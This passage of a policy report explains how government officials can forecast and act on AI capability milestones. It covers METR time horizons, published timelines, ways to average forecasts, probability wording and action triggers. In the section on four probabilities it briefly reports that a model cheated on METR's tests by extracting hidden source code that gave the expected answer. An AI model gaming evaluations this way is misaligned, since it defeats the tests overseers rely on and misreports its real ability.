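Their date for eight hours is harder to explain. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 would mean that the time horizon doubled only about once every three years. Some experts may have expected progress to stall, or METR to stop measuring. Others may not have compared their two answers. The medians also come from separate questions, so they may not describe any one person's view. An official could send panellists the doubling time that their answers imply and ask whether they meant it. By late 2026, rough estimates for newer models suggested that AI might already have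 reached eight hours.

### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both assumed a shorter doubling time because of new METR results. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If a year means 2,000 working hours, that is still eight doublings beyond the eight-hour milestone.

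That choice shows why the group became dissatisfied with time horizons, since nobody knows which one would be long enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. Their favourite uses "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The simple version assumes that the gain, meaning the uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate until it is large enough:

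months remaining = *T* × log₂[(*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)]

Here *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which AI could replace the engineers, and *T* is the number of months the gain (uplift minus 1) takes to double. Kokotajlo estimated *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and *T* at 5 months. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
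|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest | November 2027 |
| 1.04 times, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is very uncertain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought the figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about four times. The group's formal model is more complex, and members still adjust its output. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unnoticed errors.

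On 5 November METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

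This is a large change to base on one report. Anthropic's redactions prevent other forecasters from checking it, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. But according to Zvi, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so the finding was probably not wishful thinking. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Many forecasters who changed their minds in November know one another and read the same report, so officials should not count their forecasts as independent confirmation.

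### Metaculus and AI Impacts

On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, found that in 2020 forecasters put the second milestone about 50 years away, but that by late 2024 their median was 2031. The date has changed little since then, even as measured progress sped up.

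One reason may be the resolution criteria. For the first general AI system, Metaculus requires a single system that can pass a long, adversarial conversation test, answer difficult exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car. A system could automate most office work and still fail because it can't assemble the car. The "weakly general" question doesn't require robotics, but it does require playing an old video game, Montezuma's Revenge. The date for either question could therefore depend on whether anyone chooses to build and test a system that meets every condition.

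In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, if science continued without major disruption. A year earlier, answers to the same question had put the date at 2060. The survey predates every model discussed in this section, so the 13-year shift is now more informative than the 2047 date.

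### Why the dates differ so much

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | 2032 | None |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
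| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |

Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from forecasters being asked different questions. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI company could replace its researchers with AI years before it had a product that met that standard for lawyers and accountants.

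Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every occupation, and the combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for every task. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close. An official who quoted only one would give ministers a false idea of what researchers believe.

The conditions attached to a forecast also change what its date means. LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if that happened. The chance by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (80% times 50%), and the unconditional median would be in the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project's forecasts need a different correction because they assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If an official thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a long pause, a 60% forecast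 for 2027 falls to about 40%.

Some disagreement remains after these corrections. LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project looked at the same METR chart in spring 2026, yet the experts expected eight-hour tasks in 2030. A four-month doubling time from the survey's starting point of 1.5 hours gives early February 2027. They also disagree about what follows automated research. The AI Futures Project expects AI researchers to produce systems that soon match experts in nearly every field. Someone who thinks that real-world experience, data or regulation will slow AI down could accept a 2027 date for automated research and still expect AGI decades later.

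### How well past forecasts did

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about risks to humanity. By 2025 it could score 38 of them. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
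|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The observed score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The observed score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have gotten all four results wrong, so the failures are not independent. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

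The Olympiad question also shows a limit of the Brier score. A 2.3% forecast scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% forecast scores 0.84, so both look almost equally bad. But the experts thought the event was nearly four times as likely, a difference that could matter a good deal to an official deciding whether to make a contingency plan.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The group's median was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the formula. This is a good reason to start with the trend and ask panellists why their forecasts differ from it.

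LEAP has since repeated the error. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five. The panel more clearly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on its three easier tiers by 2030, but in September 2026 QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier.

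Forecasts of fast progress have also been wrong. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025) acknowledged that the very rapid progress its author had thought plausible for that year had not happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. By August, their group's estimate was 70–90%. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated the pace of progress, but by much less than LEAP's experts underestimated progress on benchmarks. However, the group was grading its own scenario and had some choice over which measures to include. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which the group acknowledged had apparently not happened.

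Naam argues that success at predicting benchmarks is weak evidence of skill at predicting real work, which is messier. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete reliably grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or the METR trend implied. If he is right, a forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still expect research to be automated years before it is.

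Economic milestones depend on more than AI's ability, because employers also have to buy the systems, reorganise work around them and accept the legal risk. LEAP's median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. It is too early to score that forecast. The panel also expected AI to do a full day of programming reliably in 2030, so its members see a long delay between AI being able to do work and people widely using it.

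Short-term accuracy does not show whose long-term forecasts to trust either. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

### Forecasting programmes for governments

Most of the superforecasters came from a government tournament. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid university teams to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project won by finding its most accurate volunteers, putting them in teams and giving their forecasts more weight.

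From 2010 to 2020, the agencies also ran a prediction market on their classified network, where analysts could use secret information. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz later interviewed national security officials about the market and concluded that the agencies had struggled to make use of it, even though research had shown that this kind of forecasting can be accurate.

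Its nearest public successor is the RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the RAND research institute. The initiative grew out of Foretell, a platform CSET started in 2020. It asks volunteers and experienced forecasters technology and security questions that matter to policymakers. The questions are public, so it can recruit widely, but forecasters cannot use companies' confidential test results.

Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for government staff, opened in April 2020. *The Economist* reported a year later that 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. A closed platform like this could include officials who have seen UK AISI's tests of unreleased models, if the agreements with developers allowed it. The British government has also bought forecasting work from Mantic, which builds AI forecasters, according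 to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

The public evidence that these programmes can produce accurate forecasts is much stronger than the evidence that officials acted on them. Participation figures show that civil servants made forecasts, and a contract shows that a department wanted some, but neither shows that a minister changed a decision. A programme could collect that evidence by recording, when it poses a question, which official asked for the answer and what they would do differently if the forecast probability were 20% rather than 80%. It could later check whether they did.

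## Combining the evidence into an estimate that officials can act on

In mid-May 2026, an official working on cyber defence might have wanted to know how likely a model was to reach the eight-hour milestone by the end of that year, a year before the formal deadline. Suppose the trend gave 80%, a panel's answers implied 5%, and a developer had said something in confidence about an unreleased model. These inputs are illustrative but plausible. The trend calculation for that month gave between 70% and 80%, and the expert panel's median forecast was 3.4 hours, so eight hours would have been a surprise.

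### Tracing each forecast to its data

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on measurements from METR. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about METR's benchmark. The AI Futures Project built its original model on METR's time horizons, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. An official who collects forecasts from these groups may therefore be getting several opinions about the same measurements.

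A correction to shared measurements can also shift everyone's forecasts at once. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. If time horizons double every four months, a 20% cut moves the predicted dates in every forecast that starts from those figures about 1.3 months later.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a coin to show why shared evidence matters. Two experts start out believing that every possible bias of the coin is equally likely. Each then sees one toss land heads, and so gives a two-thirds chance that the next toss will too. Their combined estimate should stay at two-thirds if they saw the same toss, but rise to three-quarters if they saw different ones.

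An official should therefore list the data behind each forecast and treat forecasts that use the same data as roughly one opinion. Suppose three forecasters each start at 50% and move to 67% after reading the same METR result. Each has doubled the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. An official who mistook the three forecasts for independent evidence would double the odds three times, to 8:1, and arrive at an estimate of 89%.

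### Two ways to average

The simple average of 80% and 5% is 42.5%. The main alternative is to average the log odds, which means converting each probability *p* into odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), averaging the logarithms and converting back. With two forecasts, this is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

combined odds = √(4 × 1/19) ≈ 0.46, which is a probability of about 31%

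The gap between the methods widens as one forecast approaches 0% or 100%.

| Trend | Panel | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 42.5% | 31% |
| 80% | 1% | 40.5% | 17% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 6% |

Averaging log odds gives a nearly certain forecaster more influence than a simple average does. This helps if the forecaster has good reasons but does harm if they misread the question. In this example, the 5% is the official's own inference from the panel's medians, so the simple average is safer.

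Some forecasters go further and "extremize" an average by moving it away from 50%, because several people with different evidence should together be more certain than any one of them. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that extremizing a common kind of average slightly is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also considers when to move the average towards 50% instead. Extremizing makes little sense here, since both forecasts depend on METR's data and they disagree about the direction. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5, for instance, would cut 31% to 24% without any new reason to doubt the milestone.

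### Explaining the gap before averaging

One method implies that the milestone will probably arrive and the other that it almost certainly won't, but a minister who hears "42.5%" would reasonably think that the evidence is balanced. At least one method probably leaves something out, and officials can often find out what.

The main cause here is an outdated input. When the panel's survey opened, eight hours was 2.4 doublings beyond the best 80% time horizon. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, published three days before the survey closed, left only 1.4 doublings, but many panellists had presumably answered by then. If the official keeps the panellists' implied doubling time of seven months but starts from the newer figure, the milestone arrives in late February 2027, about eight weeks too late. That figure could easily be low enough to account for the eight weeks, so the panel's view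 now supports a probability of about 35%. The simple average of 80% and 35% is 57.5%, and the log-odds average is 59%, so the choice of method hardly matters once the official has dealt with the outdated input.

The remaining disagreement is about whether growth will stay fast. The official can give each possibility its own probability:

| What happens in 2026 | Chance of this | Chance of the milestone if it does | Contribution |
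|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at the recent rate | 65% | 90% | 58.5% |
| Growth returns to the long-run rate | 25% | 35% | 8.75% |
| Leading developers all pause for months | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Total | | | about 68% |

The result is higher than the averages because this official trusts the recent trend more than the older one. Colleagues who disagree can point to the row they would change, which they could not do with an average.

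Other gaps arise because people are answering different questions. Naam thinks METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, but he could still accept a high probability for this milestone because it concerns METR's tasks. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, describes the underlying dispute as how far progress on tasks that software can check will carry over to work where success is harder to measure. When estimates differ for this reason, an official should give ministers one estimate for the benchmark and another for the work that is harder to measure.

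### Adding what a company says in confidence

Confidential evidence should change the estimate only to the extent that it adds new information. The official can judge how many times more likely the evidence would be if the milestone were reached on time than if it were not, and multiply the existing odds by that ratio.

Suppose the developer reports that its unreleased model did somewhat better on long software tasks than any public one. The official thinks there is a 60% chance of hearing this if the milestone will arrive by December and a 40% chance if it won't. The two figures are close because companies often have slightly better models in development and nobody has checked the claim. Their ratio is 1.5, so the odds rise from 2.1 to 3.15 and the probability from 68% to 76%. If government testers had measured the model themselves, the ratio could be much larger.

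If METR later publishes a result for the same model, the official should replace the company's claim with that result. Multiplying by 1.5 again would wrongly push the estimate to 83%.

METR's review of Anthropic in autumn 2026 produced an estimate that overlapped with the company's own. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration in the company's progress at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher, at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), because it included unreleased models. Since both figures rest largely on the same results, an official who had already used the 1.7 should have adjusted their estimate slightly for the unreleased models instead of treating METR's figure as independent confirmation. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times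 as fast, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, so they should barely affect the official's estimate.

### Four probabilities that people confuse

"There is a 76% chance of eight-hour AI by December" could mean at least four things. In the table, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting the capability if it exists, and a 50% chance of telling the government if it detects it.

| By 31 December 2026 | Illustrative probability | Effect of a long pause |
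|---|---|---|
| A model with the capability exists | 76% | Falls sharply, unless such a model already exists |
| Its developer has detected the capability | 61% | Falls, though staff have more time to test existing models |
| The developer has told the government | 30% | Depends on laws and agreements as well as on development |
| The capability is in wide use | 5% | Falls if releases stop as well |

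A model can have capabilities that its developer doesn't know about. Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra scored far lower on ARC-AGI-3 with a neutral setup than with OpenAI's own, so a developer that tries only one setup may miss much of what its model can do. Cheating also makes a model's ability harder to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the tests, so outsiders can learn of a finding some time after it is made.

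The difference between the first and third rows tells the official how to interpret silence. If developers would tell the government only about a real capability, and the government has heard nothing by the end of the year, the chance that the capability exists is:

(76% − 30%) ÷ (100% − 30%) ≈ 66%

So silence should lower the estimate by about ten points, but a minister who took it as proof that nothing had happened would probably be wrong.

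Wide use needs its own definition, such as a tenth of software companies giving AI day-long tasks without supervision. It depends on price as well as ability. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

Officials also need to know which estimates assume that development continues, as a trend calculation does. A panel's forecast usually allows for a pause unless the question rules one out, and a test of an existing model doesn't depend on future training. If an official averages a forecast that assumes no pause with one that allows for it, the result is not a valid estimate for either case. In this example, the estimate that assumes no long pause is 75% before the company's evidence and 82% after it. Officials should also define a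 pause, and a cancelled release such as GPT-6.1 Astra's should not count as one.

### Choosing the words

Intelligence agencies have had to turn evidence into estimates that officials can act on for every subject they cover. American analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

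| United States | Range | United Kingdom | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Over 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
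| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

The American and British scales do not match, so the simple average of 42.5% would be "unlikely" in the US and a "realistic possibility" in the UK. A minister could easily take the British phrase as a warning and the American one as reassurance. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, so an official with an estimate of 76% would round it to 75% and write "likely".

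The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and an exact percentage could look too precise. That reason is weaker for a milestone with a measured trend. People also understand the same phrase differently and often ignore a guide to its meaning, a problem that *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) set out to address in an experiment with 924 people using the American scale. Other experiments, including one in 24 countries, found that readers came closer to the intended meaning when the range appeared beside the phrase. "Likely (55–80%)" is therefore better than "likely" with a key at the back, and the official can add the central figure.

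Confidence is separate from likelihood. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low according to the information available, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. NIU (2024), a paper from the US National Intelligence University, reports that senior readers had been confused when analysts combined the two. Its example of a nonsensical pair is a judgment, made with low confidence, that a country will "almost certainly" invade tomorrow. If the evidence is that poor, the probability should be closer to 50 percent.

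The NIU paper also notes that analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default. An official can avoid this by stating what the confidence level means in practice, for example that one new METR result could move the estimate by 20 points. Kinniment and colleagues say the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, so confidence may fall even as more data comes in.

Under both countries' standards, analysts should explain how a judgement has changed since the last one and flag serious disagreement between agencies. The UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards* set the same expectations for departments. A dissenting department should give its own probability and its reason in a sentence or two. If the official only averaged the estimates, the minister wouldn't know that the department disagreed.

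### When a probability justifies action

Suppose a programme to find and fix flaws in government software costs £35 million. If a model reaches the milestone, the programme will prevent £100 million of damage. If no model does, the money is wasted. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would avoid and *p* the probability of the milestone:

- acting costs *C* whatever happens;
- waiting costs *p* × *L* on average.

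Acting is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, so the official should act when:

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

The threshold for acting is 35%. At a probability of 76%, waiting would cost £76 million on average, more than twice the price of the programme. The official who stopped at the log-odds average of 31% would have waited, and the one who used the simple average of 42.5% would have acted. If the programme cost £20 million, the threshold would be 20% and both would have acted, so the choice of average would not have affected the decision.

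*L* covers only the damage that the programme would prevent. If the programme prevented half as much, the threshold would double to 70%. The probability also has to match the decision. Cyber defenders need the probability that the capability exists, which is 76%, but an employment ministry deciding whether to retrain programmers needs the probability of wide use. That is 5%, so the ministry should probably wait.

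An estimate also has to cover the same period as the plan it informs. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, used in Britain's national risk planning, scores malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, over two years and accidents over five. An official who supplied a probability for the next seven months would understate the risk over two years.

The rule is harder to apply when the loss is uncertain. If the damage avoided could be anywhere from £50 million to £350 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 70% down to 10%. An estimate of 76% is above that whole range, so the official can act without a more precise figure for the loss. If the estimate is 42.5%, the decision depends on the size of the loss, and the official would learn more from studying the likely damage than from improving the forecast.

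The rule fails for irreversible harm. Suppose a £1 billion measure might prevent a catastrophe valued at £1 trillion. The threshold probability is 0.1%, but officials cannot use trends or panels to reliably distinguish 0.05% from 0.2%. An advocate could justify almost any measure by choosing a large enough loss. The rule also treats the decision as a single choice to act or not, but an official who waits can usually act later, unless the harm has already made that impossible.

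Barnett argues that developing a catastrophically dangerous AI model would be almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy. He sees no clear "points of no return" that would warn governments in time, so he recommends acting early. His argument is strongest for cheap measures that governments could later undo, such as tracking AI chips. It is weaker for measures that are hard to undo, because officials would then risk a permanent mistake whether or not they acted.

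### Triggers and revisions

By agreeing on triggers in advance, officials avoid arguing about the threshold at the moment when action has become expensive. A trigger needs a measurable condition, someone to judge it and an action that follows. For example:

| Condition | Judge | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate reaches 20% | Forecasting office | Ask developers every month about unreleased models |
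| The estimate reaches 35% | Forecasting office | Start fixing government software; stop only if the estimate falls below 25% |
| A government test finds an 80% time horizon above six hours | Testing institute | Warn operators of critical infrastructure within a week |

The lower stopping threshold keeps the programme from starting and stopping whenever the estimate moves by a point or two. The test result is a separate trigger because a testing institute may have it weeks before the next forecast.

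Without an agreed judge, people can dispute whether anyone has crossed a threshold. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report on Anthropic and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. That was one reader's interpretation, and a government relying on the threshold would have needed to know whose interpretation counted. The American order of June 2026 avoids this problem for cyber capabilities by leaving the decision to the Director of the NSA.

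The start date depends on how long the action takes. If fixing the software takes four months and the trend puts the milestone at 21 October, work has to start by 21 June. An official who counted back from the end of the year would start two months too late.

The official should probably revise the estimate at least every quarter, because the best time horizon grows by about two-thirds in three months if it doubles every four. The official should also revise it within a week of a major test result, a long pause or a change in METR's method. Schedules slip if nobody is responsible for them. The AI Futures Project finished its second-quarter 2026 update in August, partly because its members were busy with other publications.

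The estimate should fall as time passes without the milestone. Suppose the 76% was spread evenly over the months to December, and half of that time has passed without the milestone. Dividing the remaining 38% by the 62% chance that the milestone would not have been reached by now gives a new estimate of 61%. This calculation is valid only if officials would have known about a success, and judging by the 30% in the earlier table, they might not have.

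### A model estimate and its review

Using the same invented inputs, the official might send ministers this:

> As of 15 May 2026, we think it likely (55–80%) that an AI model that can complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, as measured by METR, will exist by 31 December 2026. Our central figure is 75%, or just over 80% if leading developers do not pause for months. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because it depends mainly on one organisation's measurements, which include few tasks this long. A single new result could move the figure by 20 points. We think it unlikely (about 30%) that a developer will have told us of such a model by the end of the year, and see only a remote chance (about 5%) that companies will be using the capability widely by then. The finance ministry puts the main figure at 40% because it expects growth in task length to return to its slower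 rate since 2019. We raised our figure from 30% in April because METR's best published result has doubled since then, and because of confidential information from one developer. The estimate is above the 35% trigger, so work on government software should begin by 21 June. We would go below 50% if METR's best result were still under four hours on 1 October. We will revise this estimate on 1 July, or within a week of a major test result.

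Someone who did not write the estimate should review it before it goes to ministers. The reviewer should look for these errors:

- **Double counting.** Remove METR's May result and see how many of the supporting forecasts would change. If all of them would, they are one source.
- **A changed question.** Check that every input uses 80% reliability, the same tasks and the same deadline. A 50% time horizon would make the milestone look much closer.
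- **Mixed conditions.** Find out which inputs assume no pause, and whether the author adjusted them before combining them.
- **The wrong probability for the decision.** The chance that a model exists cannot justify spending that depends on wide use.
- **Silence read as absence.** Ask how likely officials were to hear of the capability if it existed.
- **Words that do not fit the number.** Compare each phrase with the scale, and make sure that no sentence combines likelihood with confidence.
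- **A missing dissent.** Ask the people who disagreed whether they recognise their view in the text.
- **A threshold set afterwards.** Check the date on which officials agreed the 35% trigger. If they chose it after seeing the estimate, they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.
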